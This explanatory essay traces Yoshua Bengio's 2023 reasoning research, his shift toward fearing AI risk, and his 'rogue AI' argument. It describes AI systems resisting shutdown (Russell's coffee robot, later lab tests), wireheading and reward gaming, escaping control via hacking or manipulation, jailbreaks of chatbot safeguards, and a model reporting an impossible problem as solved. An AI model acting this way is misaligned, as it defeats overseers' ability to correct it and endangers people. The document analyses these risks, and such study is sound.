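# Yoshua Bengio's March 2023 post on scaling and his change of mind about AI risk

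## What did Bengio propose in March 2023?

Yoshua Bengio is a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and one of the founders of deep learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that trains neural networks. These networks consist of many simple numerical units, and training uses examples to adjust the connections between them. Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, introduces him as the most cited computer scientist of all time.

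Large language models (LLMs) are the neural networks behind products such as ChatGPT. Engineers train them on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. For several years before 2023, companies had improved them mainly by scaling, enlarging the network, its training data and the computing power while changing little in the design. The gains follow a regular curve. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes forecasting GPT-4's prediction error from smaller training runs that used as little as a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

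Bengio also uses a distinction from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. System 1 is fast, associative thinking, such as recognising a face. System 2 is slow, deliberate thinking, such as doing long division. Many researchers liken LLMs to System 1.

On 21 March 2023 Bengio and his doctoral student Edward J. Hu published *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML*, a plan for adding the abilities that System 2 supplies. The post restated a position Bengio had held for years. *Generative Flow Networks*, an earlier post on the same website, dates his talks and papers on the subject back to 2017. In the last days of December 2022 he also made the case to a wider audience in *Hopes for 2023*, in the newsletter The Batch. He wrote that recent progress had come largely by brute force, and that more of the same would not close the gap with people. A person picks up a new video game quickly,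 while a deep learning system needs an enormous amount of play. He added that such systems are often sure of themselves when wrong, which is amusing in a text generator but can kill someone in a self-driving car. He hoped that 2023 would bring progress on neural nets that reason.

### Knowledge and inference

Bengio and Hu began the March post by conceding that scaling works and that researchers should be wary of building knowledge into AI by hand if the result no longer scales. They noted that intelligence in nature also relies on very large networks. But LLMs, they wrote, still made factual errors and behaved unpredictably in use. Better filters and prompts might help for a while, but they thought more scaling was "unlikely to resolve these reliability issues". As evidence, they cited the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. They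 concluded that networks need further "inductive biases", meaning built-in tendencies towards some kinds of solution over others.

They define reasoning as knowledge plus inference. They write inference as P(solution | query, knowledge), the probability of a solution given a question and what one knows. Inference means finding the peaks of that distribution, which are the few good solutions among an astronomical number of possible ones. A solution can include an explanation of how the answer follows from the question.

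These two ingredients call for networks of different sizes. The world model, the part of a system that holds knowledge of how things work, should be compact. The rules of Go are few, and a model that has captured them can account for games that weren't in its training data. A big network trained on limited data can overfit, which means it memorises chance patterns in that data. Inference, however, improves with size. The rules of Go generate more possible games than any machine can search, and a network needs to be very large to play at champion level.

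An LLM uses one network both to model the world and to make inferences. Bengio and Hu call this its "Achilles' heel" for robust reasoning. They argue that a network large enough to make good inferences has room to learn a needlessly complicated model of the world, which generalises badly. This first-principles argument is plausible, but the post offers no experiment comparing a combined system with one that uses separate networks.

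Their remedy is to divide the work. The world model should consist of reusable pieces, so that one can change without the others, as when a driver learns a new traffic law and keeps following the rest. They suggest that people can do this partly because working memory holds only a few concepts at a time, which forces knowledge into compact form. The model should also represent cause and effect. A system that correctly represents rain as the cause of a wet road, and not the reverse, can predict what happens when someone wets the road themselves. Finally, the model should represent its own uncertainty, since any finite dataset fits many different world models and a system that relies on only one may be confidently wrong.

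The second component is the inference machine, which searches for answers consistent with the world model. Classical search methods start over with each question and try many candidates. Bengio and Hu want amortized inference, in which the system does the search once, during training, and then gives good answers quickly. They compare this to a scientist who spends two decades in school and can then solve in minutes problems that would otherwise take a very long time.

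In rough outline, each training step would give the inference machine a question, such as how to make fluffy brioche. The machine would propose an answer, the world model would score how well it fits the relevant knowledge about baking, and the score would be used to adjust the network. Because the practice questions come from inside the system, only computing power limits their number, and even a gigantic network would not easily overfit. The post's title refers to this plan to scale up the inference machine, where scaling helps, but not the world model, where it can hurt.

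Unlimited practice only makes the inference machine faithful to the world model, so if the world model is wrong about yeast, every recipe will be wrong too. Most of the difficulty is therefore in learning a good world model from limited real data. The post gives little detail on how to do this. The authors suggest that in the short term researchers might steer existing language models towards modular and causal knowledge, and that in the long term they should separate the two components and train them together.

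### Sampling in proportion to the score

The group's tool for this job was the generative flow network, or GFlowNet. It builds a candidate step by step, as one might build a molecule atom by atom, and receives a score for the finished object. The training has an unusual target. The network should produce each candidate with a probability proportional to its score:

P(x) = R(x) / (sum of the scores of all candidates)

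Suppose a question has three possible answers, with scores of 6, 3 and 1. The scores add up to 10, so a well-trained GFlowNet gives the first answer 60% of the time, the second 30% and the third 10%. A system that purely maximises reward learns to always give the first.

The name comes from a picture of water running through branching channels. Ten litres enter. At the first fork, one litre goes right to the answer scored 1 and nine go left. At the next fork, the nine split into six for the answer scored 6 and three for the answer scored 3. A network that picks each branch in proportion to the water in it reaches the top answer with probability 9/10 × 6/9 = 6/10. Such a network is unnecessary for three answers, but no computer can list all possible molecules, or all possible theories of some data, or add up their scores, so the network must learn the flows from the paths it tries. Bengio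 writes that he used to think sampling from many separate peaks in such a space was intractable.

The method is especially useful when the candidates are theories and the score combines a theory's prior plausibility with its fit to the data. The samples then follow the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability of each theory given the data. Bengio and Hu list uses in drug discovery, scheduling computations and working out which variables cause which. These are all bounded problems with a score that someone can define, whereas a world model for ordinary life is much more ambitious.

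Bengio discussed the technical side further that spring on Craig Smith's podcast, Eye on AI, in an interview recorded after he had signed an open letter asking for a pause on the largest AI systems. He had tested ChatGPT on arithmetic and found that it did very well with one-digit numbers but usually failed with three-digit numbers, even when he told it to work step by step. It also gave wrong explanations for its wrong answers. Bengio saw this as a weakness in reasoning, specifically in chaining many small steps, that went beyond the familiar problem of invented facts. He contrasted ChatGPT with the Go-playing program AlphaGo, which he described as pure inference because it learns by playing against itself under rules that already contain all the knowledge it needs.

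Bengio had argued for a world model beside the inference machine, but he then told Smith that the system needs a distribution over world models instead of a single one, because many theories fit the same observations. A neural network can generate the relevant piece of theory whenever a question calls for it, and each piece can still be checked. For example, if the theory is that force equals mass times acceleration, one can measure all three and compute how well they match. The system can go ahead when two good theories agree about what to do, but should be careful when they disagree.

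Bengio had already hinted at this in the March post, where he remarked that the same inference machinery could predict what the world model should be. The revision makes the original scheme less tidy, because knowledge now comes from another large generative network instead of a small separate store. The revised scheme still separates proposing a theory from testing it against data.

### What the post says about danger

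In the March post, Bengio and Hu discuss danger only as unreliability. They write that it is hard to entrust a system "of which we have little understanding" with important tasks. They call any sign of inverse scaling alarming for people who assume that larger models must be more reliable. They also warn that relying on one world model can produce confidently wrong results, such as "unsafe decisions". For this last problem they propose a technical solution, a system that can gauge its own uncertainty and will therefore handle risks better.

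The March 2023 post does not mention people misusing AI, regulation, or loss of control, in which nobody can correct or stop a system that acts on its own. Its stated goal is "human-level robust reasoning", and it does not suggest that reaching this goal might be a problem.

### How the forecast has fared

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) is the organisers' full account of the contest, which drew 99 submissions over two rounds and awarded eleven third prizes of $5,000 each. No entry won a second prize or the $100,000 grand prize, because none had shown convincingly that the failure it demonstrated mattered in the real world. The winning tasks are easy for people. In one, Memo Trap, the model must complete the saying "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy", but larger models more often wrote "fonder". In another, Hindsight Neglect, the model is told about a bet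 with a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, is told that the bettor won, and must judge whether the bet was wise.

So Bengio and Hu described the result correctly, but it was weaker support than it sounds, because the contest was designed to find such cases. Several of the tasks test a model's ability to resist a habit more than its ability to reason. As McKenzie and colleagues themselves point out, the right answer in Modus Tollens, the most purely logical of these tasks, is always "Yes", so a small model that merely leans towards "Yes" gets full marks.

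The trend was also already reversing on some tasks. Wei, Kim and colleagues tested Google's PaLM models in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022), which they later extended to all eleven tasks. The largest PaLM model took about five times as much computing power to train as any model in the contest. Performance still got steadily worse with size on only four tasks. On six it fell and then recovered, and on one it rose. The recovery was often partial, with the largest model no better than the smallest. OpenAI reported that GPT-4, released the same month as the March post, scored about 100% on Hindsight Neglect, where its predecessors' scores had been declining. GPT-4 also did well on Modus Tollens, but it did worse than every GPT-3 model on Memo Trap.

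Two years later, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, gave nine of the contest's tasks to Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. All three scored above 98% on Modus Tollens, and on most tasks accuracy held steady or rose as the reasoning grew longer. They then built new tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. In one, the model is told that it has a board game and a video game, given some irrelevant percentages, and asked how many games it has. Claude Opus 4 answered correctly without extended reasoning. With a long chain of reasoning, it recognized that the question was simple but returned to the percentages and answered 26, twice the 13 in one of them.

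By late 2026, Bengio's complaint about three-digit sums is out of date. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) lists among the recent gains of language models a gold-medal performance at the ICPC World Finals, a programming contest for university teams, and AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Bengio had already acknowledged the change in *The future of AI* (2025), where a slide on the remaining gaps to human-level AI described reasoning as "still some incoherences, outstanding progress over past year".

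Reliability has improved less completely. Kelly and colleagues at Google wrote 544 prompts that people find easy, each derived from a question that at least one model had missed, and tested 18 models on them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single attempt. Their average fell to 85.8% when the researchers required a correct answer every time, across repeated runs and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with it than with text. The prompts were built from known failures, so these figures exaggerate how often models fail in ordinary use, but the gap between usually right and always right is real. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) found a similar gap between two versions of GPT-6. Of 25 solvable problems, one version solved all of them in all three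 runs, while the other solved only 16 that consistently, although their first-run scores had been too close to tell apart. According to the paper's full title, a model can notice that a problem is impossible "yet still report it as solved", which is close to the confident error that worried Bengio.

Inverse scaling, where larger models do worse than smaller ones, still occurs in a minority of cases. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found it on 7.7% of benchmark problems. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) examined 375 cases in which a larger vision-language model had done worse than a smaller one. Step-by-step reasoning removed the typical deficit, but the larger model still did worse in about a quarter of the cases.

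None of this cleanly tests Bengio and Hu's prediction that *further scaling* would probably not fix reliability, because the models of 2026 are products of two other changes as well as scaling. The first is reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, in which the model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to a correct result. The second is longer thinking at answer time, which uses computing power on each question as well as on training. In *AI can learn to think before it speaks*, Bengio singled out this second change when he discussed OpenAI's o1 model, which scored 83% on a mathematics contest where the company's earlier GPT-4o scored about 13%.

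GPT-4 is no better as a test case, since OpenAI disclosed neither its size nor its training method. The PaLM experiment comes closest, because the training recipe stayed largely fixed while the models grew, but its result was mixed. When Wei and colleagues showed the models one worked example with its reasoning spelled out, accuracy on Modus Tollens rose to nearly 100% at every size, including the smallest, whereas an enormous increase in scale had not raised it that far.

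A defender of scaling can fairly reply that the new methods use the same kind of network and also need vast computing power. Settling the matter would require training a network of 2026 size only to predict text and making it answer immediately. Bengio can claim some credit for the direction things took. He had told Smith to picture the world model as a proof checker that rewards an inference machine for valid steps, and reinforcement learning on mathematics with checkable answers is similar. But the resulting models still keep knowledge and inference in one network, the arrangement he and Hu had called the Achilles' heel.

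## When and why did he change his mind about AI risk?

Eight days after he and Hu published the March plan, Bengio signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4. He had first encountered the arguments for fearing AI about a decade earlier, and he debated them in public in 2019. He had put them aside mainly because he thought the machines they described were a very long way off.

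### His views before ChatGPT

MIT Technology Review published Will Knight's interview with Bengio, *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, in 2016, when Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking were warning about AI. Bengio said that some people were grossly overestimating the progress. Knight asked whether an AI might improve itself until nobody could control it. Bengio replied that machines improve very slowly, from millions of examples and only in narrow areas, and that the algorithms in his field were nothing like self-programming viruses. He said he was more worried "in a foreseeable future" about military uses, manipulative advertising and lost jobs than about "computers taking over the world".

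By 2019 Bengio took the possibility more seriously. That year Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued in Scientific American that intelligence does not come with a drive to dominate. This led to a long Facebook argument, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, answered LeCun with a toy problem in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that disables the person. Its best plan then includes pressing the button, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive. LeCun replied that designers would have to be very stupid to leave out safeguards, and that they could correct the robot's objective when it went wrong.

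Bengio moderated, and his own position fell between the two. He thought the outcome depended on whether people could handle misalignment, a mismatch between what people want from an AI system and what it pursues. He wrote that it was "not clear we can for sure", though it seemed reasonable to expect that they would in time. He suggested that LeCun and Zador would accept a 99.9% chance of success but Russell would not. He also raised two points that the others had mostly not addressed: even with good safety methods, one greedy or careless person could still release a dangerous system, and as systems gain power, each mistake does more harm and leaves less time to react. But he believed such machines were "not for tomorrow".

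Bengio had already granted much of Russell's case in 2019. He had also read Russell's book *Human Compatible* before publication. He described its effect on him in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, posted on 12 August 2023. He wrote that he had understood the argument intellectually but had not taken in what it meant for his own career. Human-level AI seemed to him decades or centuries away, and it would probably look so different from existing systems that nobody could yet design safeguards for it. He also expected society to enjoy the benefits of AI long before human-level AI arrived. He put his public efforts into nearer problems, such as discrimination and autonomous weapons, and helped to start the Montreal Declaration, a set of principles for responsible AI.

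Bengio made a more dismissive-sounding remark that year, calling fears of losing control "ridiculous" in The New York Times. When Rob Wiblin reminded him of it in *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (80,000 Hours, 2026), Bengio said he thought he had meant the Terminator films, including their time travel. The Facebook thread supports him, because there he also separated Russell's concern from the "terminator scenarios" in the media.

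### From ChatGPT to the Senate

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Bengio says he first looked for its failures and found them, which suggested to him that it was still far from System 2 reasoning. Over the next month or two he grew increasingly impressed. Yet at the end of December he was still arguing in The Batch that more scaling would not close the gap with people. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and his plan with Hu followed a week later.

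The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, organised the open letter, which came out on 29 March. The institute wanted laboratories to pause for at least six months and use the time to agree on safety protocols. At the press conference, Bengio admitted that six months would not be enough to find all the solutions, "but we have to start somewhere" (*Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, from Mila, the Quebec institute he founded).

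His signature surprised people who knew him as a cautious voice. Craig Smith raised this with him on Eye on AI, noting that Hinton and LeCun had not signed. Bengio replied that he had not written the letter, that the organisers had not made a change he proposed, and that he thought the companies were unlikely to comply. He said he signed because AI had crossed a threshold. People could no longer be sure whether they were talking to a machine, and somebody could exploit that to damage democracy. A year earlier he might not have signed. He supported the pause, but he wanted it to cover every company and eventually every country. He thought even China might agree, since its government had its own reasons to fear what these systems could do to public opinion.

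In April he set out his reasons in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*. Nearly all of them concern what people might do with AI. He feared disinformation and a few individuals, companies or countries gaining too much power. He wrote that it would be "technically wrong" to claim that GPT-4 would become autonomous and threaten humanity. He saw harm from malicious or careless users as the likely danger. He also warned that somebody might build autonomous systems whose behaviour departs from human goals, but he called this a longer-term risk that is hard to predict.

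One of the questions Bengio answered was why he had signed alongside people whose politics he opposed. He replied that he disagreed with much of what others had written about existential risk under the name of "long-termism", the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. He argued that dangers are less certain the further off they are, and that harm to people alive today is much more tangible. He described himself as fundamentally optimistic about technology.

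Loss of control became central to Bengio's public argument in May. Early that month he proposed an AI that would explain the world without acting in it, and later he published "How Rogue AIs may Arise", on how a system might escape human control. He and Hinton were then the lead signatories of a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, as Garrison Lovely recounts in Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are "Playing Dice with Humanity's Future"*. This was less than two months after his post on "long-termism". He first warned about the new systems in March, but his public emphasis on extinction dates from May. TIME at first reported that he had begun speaking out in May, then corrected the date to March.

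Bengio still warned about misuse. *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), which he gave to a US Senate subcommittee on 25 July, begins with people who deliberately use AI to do harm, for instance to design a biological weapon. It then covers accidents and bias in AI tools, and finally loss of control. In that last scenario, as in Russell's coffee robot example, an AI system may conclude that it can't achieve its goal if somebody turns it off, and so resist. Bengio told the senators that this might sound like science fiction but was "sound and real computer science".

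He also listed four areas where they could intervene: who has access to powerful systems, how well the systems' goals match what people intend, how capable they are, and how much they can do in the world. His proposals included licences for those who build or use the most capable systems, independent audits, and a ban on some kinds of advanced AI until there was clear evidence that they were safe. In 2016 he had asked society to find a "collective response" to misuse, but by July 2023 he wanted public research on the scale of the space programme into defences against rogue AI.

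### Why he moved

Bengio gave the fullest explanation in his August 2023 post. He was first shaken to see that the best systems had largely mastered language, which neither he nor many of his colleagues had expected. ChatGPT still made things up and contradicted itself, but most of the time it could at least appear to reason. With GPT-4, progress on System 2 abilities was obvious, and he thought the design had probably changed little, the main differences being more computing power and more or better training.

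This is in tension with his March forecast that more scaling was unlikely to make language models reliable. In June, he went further in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, writing that the models had reached their level of competence "simply because of scale". The two positions are compatible, because a system can become much more capable and still be unreliable. He also still thought something was missing. He told the Senate that he and LeCun believed researchers lacked some of the ingredients for reasoning, while Hinton thought they probably had all the necessary ones. But he had clearly underestimated how far scale alone would go. His evidence about the role of scale is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI kept the details of GPT-4 secret and he acknowledged that he was guessing about what had changed.

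His own research alarmed him too. For more than two years he had been working on a way to train large networks that might close the System 2 gap. If language models had already come most of the way and his method could supply the rest, human-level AI might be close. In June, when asked what superhuman AI might look like, Bengio suggested taking existing generative models and training them as "inference machines", as in the March plan. He had presented that plan as the way to robust reasoning, and it was now his working hypothesis for how a dangerous system might come about. The worry depends on the method working at that scale, which nobody had shown. He answered that billions of dollars were going into the same problem, so somebody might solve it even if he did not.

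Bengio also came to think that human-level AI would not stay at human level for long. He took this argument from a talk Hinton gave in Cambridge in May. Computers can copy what they have learned to one another far faster than people can share knowledge through speech, which carries about 39 bits per second. A machine built on the principles of human intelligence would therefore learn far more than any person can. People were also already turning chatbots into agents. AutoGPT, for example, let a language model pursue goals on the internet. And a little extra training could turn a harmless model into a malicious one at almost no cost.

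He then started reading more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. This is the most important step in his reasoning, because short timelines are not frightening if AI systems will do as they are told. A few months later he told Lovely on Obsolete that it was like adding one and one. Russell's book had persuaded him that safety was hard, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 persuaded him that there might be little time. LeCun's case suggests that both beliefs are necessary for alarm. According to Bengio's testimony, LeCun had also come to expect human-level AI within a few years to a couple of decades. Yet LeCun still regarded the apocalyptic warnings as overblown. The two men differed over the question they had argued about in 2019, whether designers can build in safeguards that hold.

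Bengio thought that scientists should avoid claims they cannot support, but that people making decisions have to take precautions before the evidence is complete. He did not claim to know that disaster was coming. In the August post, he recalled a 1939 disagreement between two physicists about what caution meant. Enrico Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at about 10% and thought it conservative to play the possibility down, while Leo Szilard thought it conservative to assume that it would happen and prepare.

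### How soon?

In June 2023 Bengio wrote that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had shortened his forecast for superhuman intelligence from between 20 and 100 years to between 5 and 20 (2028 to 2043), with 95% confidence in the new range. In August he gave the same range with 90% confidence, this time for human-level AI, and described his earlier expectation as "decades to centuries". He never explained how he arrived at the figures, and the changes in wording suggest an informed judgement more than a calculation. The difference between the two levels probably mattered little to him, because he expected human-level AI to become superhuman almost automatically. He worried most about the early end of the range, and told the Senate that five years would be too short for governments and international bodies to prepare.

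His most recent estimate is looser. In January 2026, Business Today's *Human-Level AI In Just 5 Years?* (2026) reported that he thought AI might perform most human tasks within five years, by early 2031, or might take longer if it runs into limits that nobody has yet seen. He gave no date for the slower case. A month later he objected to the idea of a single moment at which AI reaches human level. Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026) quotes him as saying that future systems will be "extremely stupid and weak in some ways" and still dangerous in the wrong hands. This fits the uneven abilities of 2026 models, and it makes his 2023 forecast harder to score, because a system could become dangerous without matching people at everything.

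### His later accounts

Bengio rejects the best-known description of his state of mind in 2023. On 31 May the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio feels 'lost' over life's work* quoted him as saying, "You could say I feel lost." Fortune repeated the quotation the same day in *One of A.I.'s 3 'godfathers' says he has regrets* (Pringle, 2023). Bengio wrote in August that he had never told the BBC or anyone else that he felt lost over his life's work. Only a recording could settle what he said. Both sides agree that he also told the BBC that it was emotionally challenging for people who had built their careers on the idea of doing something useful. He explained that he had been reconsidering whether his work matched his values. He was also thinking of his grandson, then 20 months old.

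Since then he has put more weight on emotion in explaining the change. In April 2026 he told Wiblin that he had been "hiding behind the belief" that the danger was far off, because a researcher who is making AI smarter wants to feel good about the work. He said that reason alone was too weak to overcome this, but love for his children was strong enough. Wiblin objected that sceptics also give psychological explanations for why people worry about AI, such as having read too much science fiction, and that these never persuade him. Bengio agreed that one still has to answer the arguments one by one. He added that he had spent some time looking for somebody who could reassure him and had not found anyone.

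Bengio (2026) gave his harshest account of himself in an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, published in the newsletter Transformer on 8 October 2026. He wrote that he had minimised his colleagues' warnings and fallen into "motivated reasoning", believing whatever allowed him to continue the work he loved. When ChatGPT came out, the conflict became too much, and "from that point on" he decided to devote his life to reducing the risks.

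Bengio's admission about his motives dates back to at least August 2023, when he wrote of "looking the other way". But the letter is unfair to his earlier self, since in 2019 he pressed LeCun to answer Russell and wrote that it was not too early to start thinking about the problem. It also makes the change look much faster than it was. In the months after ChatGPT's release, he called for neural nets that reason, published a plan for building them, and declared himself an optimist. TIME reported that he had a "visceral" reaction to ChatGPT but needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust. In late August 2023, he still only intended to start moving his research towards safety. He addressed the letter to researchers he wants to leave their jobs, and a story with one clear turning point suits that purpose.

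In another late version, quoted by Fortune (2025), he says that his turning point came with ChatGPT and his grandson, when he realised that the boy might not have a life in 20 years, "because we're starting to see AI systems that are resisting being shut down". Laboratory tests showed this behaviour mostly in 2024 and 2025, and in his Senate testimony he still described an AI that resists shutdown as a hypothetical scenario. The test results may well be a reason for his fear now, but they can't have changed his mind in early 2023.

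The accounts from 2023 are closer to the events, and they agree with what he published at the time. Bengio wrote that his concern "gradually grew during the winter and spring", so he wrote the March plan while his mind was changing. The plan does not mention catastrophe, but this does not show that he was unworried, since a technical post written with a student is not an obvious place for such doubts. He also signed the pause letter and still explained to Smith, in the same interview, how he hoped to build machines that reason. Most likely he was already worried that March about what others would do with AI, but had not yet concluded that his own research might be part of the danger. He had reached that conclusion by August, when he wrote that everyone was racing to build systems that nobody could control, "myself included until now".

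## How does "How Rogue AIs may Arise" argue that AI could be catastrophic?

In late May 2023, Bengio set out his case in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* as a series of numbered hypotheses and claims, almost like a proof. He defined a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that "could" act with catastrophic results for much of humanity, and wrote that no such system existed yet. Much of the argument depends on the word "could", which means that an AI can be potentially rogue without ever hurting anyone.

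### From brains to rogue AI

Hypothesis 1 is that a machine can have human-level intelligence, because brains are biological machines. Bengio says that anyone who rejects this must either believe that intelligence requires something supernatural or deny that it consists of computations that other hardware could run.

Hypothesis 2 is that a computer able to learn as well as a person would generally surpass people. It could share what it learns with its copies, the advantage Hinton stressed, and it could also read the whole internet and use far more energy. A brain runs on about 12 watts, while a cluster of 10,000 chips for training an LLM uses around a million watts. Bengio concedes that evolution has given brains some useful learning tricks that AI still lacks.

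From these he derives three claims:

- **Claim 1:** people could build an autonomous AI that pursues goals and is smarter than any human. This rests on both hypotheses, plus the fact that reinforcement learning already produces systems that pursue goals.
- **Claim 2:** such an AI is potentially rogue unless its goals guarantee that it will avoid harming humanity. This needs neither hypothesis and follows almost directly from the definitions.
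- **Claim 3:** once somebody knows the principles of superintelligence, somebody could build a potentially rogue AI. This combines the first two claims with the premise that nobody knows how to guarantee alignment.

Bengio illustrates claim 2 with an AI that people ask to fix climate change. It designs a virus that kills much of humanity, because its instructions were vague about harm and people were the main obstacle. The claim also assumes that superior intelligence would give an AI the power to do such things. Bengio supports this assumption by suggesting that an AI without a body could still exploit weaknesses in computer security or manipulate people through language.

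The weakest step in the argument is from "possible" to "soon". A human-level machine may be possible in principle without anyone working out how to build it. Claim 3 allows for this, since it applies only once the principles are known. But Bengio then cites claim 3 as showing that a recipe for rogue AI is "only a matter of time", which it does not show. He expected the recipe soon because of the progress he had seen in ChatGPT and GPT-4.

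### Routes to disaster

The fastest route to catastrophe is for someone to build a rogue AI on purpose. Bengio writes that hatred, cults and psychotic episodes already lead some people to violence, but few of them have the means to kill on a large scale. A nuclear bomb takes huge amounts of money and expertise to build and destroys only one city, whereas a rogue AI might need only a public recipe and affordable hardware. He took little comfort from ChatGPT's safeguards, because users had found ways around them within months.

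A rogue AI could also come from people who mean no harm. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and control, so an AI may pursue these as instrumental goals, meaning steps toward the goal it was given. Bengio imagines one that turns most of the planet into computing equipment to do its job better. He gave a more careful version of the argument in July 2024 in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. In that version, an AI has a main goal and a safety rule written in ordinary language, which can only approximate what people find unacceptable. The problem arises when the AI can't easily satisfy both, because a powerful search for solutions will then tend to find readings of the rule that fit its wording but defeat its purpose, much as teams of lawyers do for their clients.

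Wireheading is an extreme case of the same problem. The name comes from experiments in which an animal could press a lever to send a pleasurable current into its brain, and kept pressing until it died of hunger or thirst. An AI might take control of whatever delivers its reward. Keeping the reward coming could then override every other instruction, and anyone able to switch the AI off would be a threat to that reward.

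Bengio compares this to corporations. Society wants them to supply useful things without doing harm, but it can only give them a measurable version of that goal, such as making a profit within the law. Some companies pollute and pay the fine because it costs less than the profit they make. Others lobby to change the laws they are judged by, which resembles wireheading. The comparison shows well how a measurable target can drift from its purpose. It is less convincing as a forecast of catastrophe, because companies depend on employees, who can refuse, and on governments, which have passed antitrust and pollution laws. Bengio's answer is that an AI could be smarter than the largest company and run without any people involved.

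His other two routes concern why anyone would build such systems. Many researchers are drawn to making human-like beings, with emotions or even consciousness. Evolution gave every animal a strong survival instinct, and he thinks it would be reckless to give that instinct to something more intelligent than people. Competition also favors such systems, because companies and armies keep whatever works best, and a more autonomous system can often learn faster and get more done. Thousands of small changes, each selected because it performs well, could add up to a dangerous design that no one chose.

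### What he wanted governments to do

Bengio proposed banning AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 if they have autonomy and agency (the capacity to pursue goals by planning and acting). He called this "a good start". The ban would have allowed more powerful systems that only answered questions, in line with his view that AI without agency is the safest kind. He hoped the United States, China and Russia would sign a treaty because a rogue AI would threaten all of them. No such ban has been adopted, and companies now sell agents far more capable than GPT-4.

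He also called for less inequality, better mental health care and an end to war, to reduce the number of people who might want to destroy humanity. These reforms might be good in themselves, but they are a poor defence against this threat, because by his own account a single determined person is enough, and no reform can bring the number of such people to zero.

The remaining option is to limit access. In his June 2023 FAQ, Bengio wanted neutral international organisations to develop the most powerful systems without publishing their code. A year later, he noted that only a few companies make the advanced chips needed for training. Governments could require these chips to run only approved programs, but he admitted that this might fail if training became far cheaper.

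Strict limits on access raise the question of how closely to watch people. Some had considered a world dictatorship that constantly surveils every citizen, and Bengio cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom for this idea. Bengio rejects it as an attack on human rights that would also fail, because such a government would put its own power first. He accepts narrower oversight, like the checks that governments already make on weapons and large money transfers. He concedes that some groups might still work in secret, so he wants a safe superhuman AI, under international control, to help defend everyone else.

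### Would anyone build it, and would it win?

If every step holds, the conclusion is still only that somebody could build a rogue AI. Bengio says so himself. For a catastrophe, somebody must also build one and the defences must fail. In the FAQ he turned these gaps into a poll, asking experts for four probabilities:

- **A:** within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI that a midsize company can afford.
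- **B:** if so, someone will deliberately give it a catastrophic goal.
- **C:** if so, someone will make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- **D:** if B or C happens, existing defences will prevent a catastrophe.

He combines them like this:

risk = A × [1 − (1 − B) × (1 − C)] × (1 − D)

The middle term is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, if the two are independent. With invented values of 50% for A, 40% for B, 50% for C and 90% for D, the middle term is 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, and the risk is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.1, or 3.5%. Somebody who agrees about everything else but gives the defences only a 50% chance of working gets 17.5%, which is five times as high.

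D also covers only *existing* defences. Critics reply that by the time anyone can build a rogue AI, defenders will have powerful AI too, and more of it, since most people don't want to destroy the world. In the FAQ, Bengio partly agrees. Safe AI could help detect new pathogens and protect computer networks, and a large and varied set of safe systems should help counter a rogue one. But the defenders must first know how to make their own AI safe. He worries most that one group will find an improvement that puts its system so far ahead of all the others that the number of weaker defenders may not matter.

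In July 2024 Bengio added that the larger side may not win even if the AIs are equally capable, because some weapons favour the attacker. Somebody can develop a biological weapon in secret and release it all at once, while the defenders still have to find a cure. Human attackers hesitate because the disease might kill them too, but an AI wouldn't have that fear. This is a good reason not to assume that the majority would win, but it doesn't show that the attacker would, since an AI would still have to obtain materials and get the weapon made without anyone noticing.

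Bengio took part in the Munk Debate on 22 June 2023, a public debate in Canada where the audience votes before and after. He and the physicist Max Tegmark defended the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, opposed it.

According to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, LeCun said people will keep AI under control, continuing his 2019 argument that designers can build in safeguards. In the FAQ, Bengio answers one version of this idea, that people can simply unplug a dangerous machine. He says that software is easy to copy, that an AI might gain power too fast or too quietly for anyone to react, and that people who depend on it may not want it switched off. He answers another version, that nobody will build an AI they know to be unsafe, by pointing to the first atomic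 bomb test in 1945, which went ahead despite uncertainty about whether it might ignite the atmosphere.

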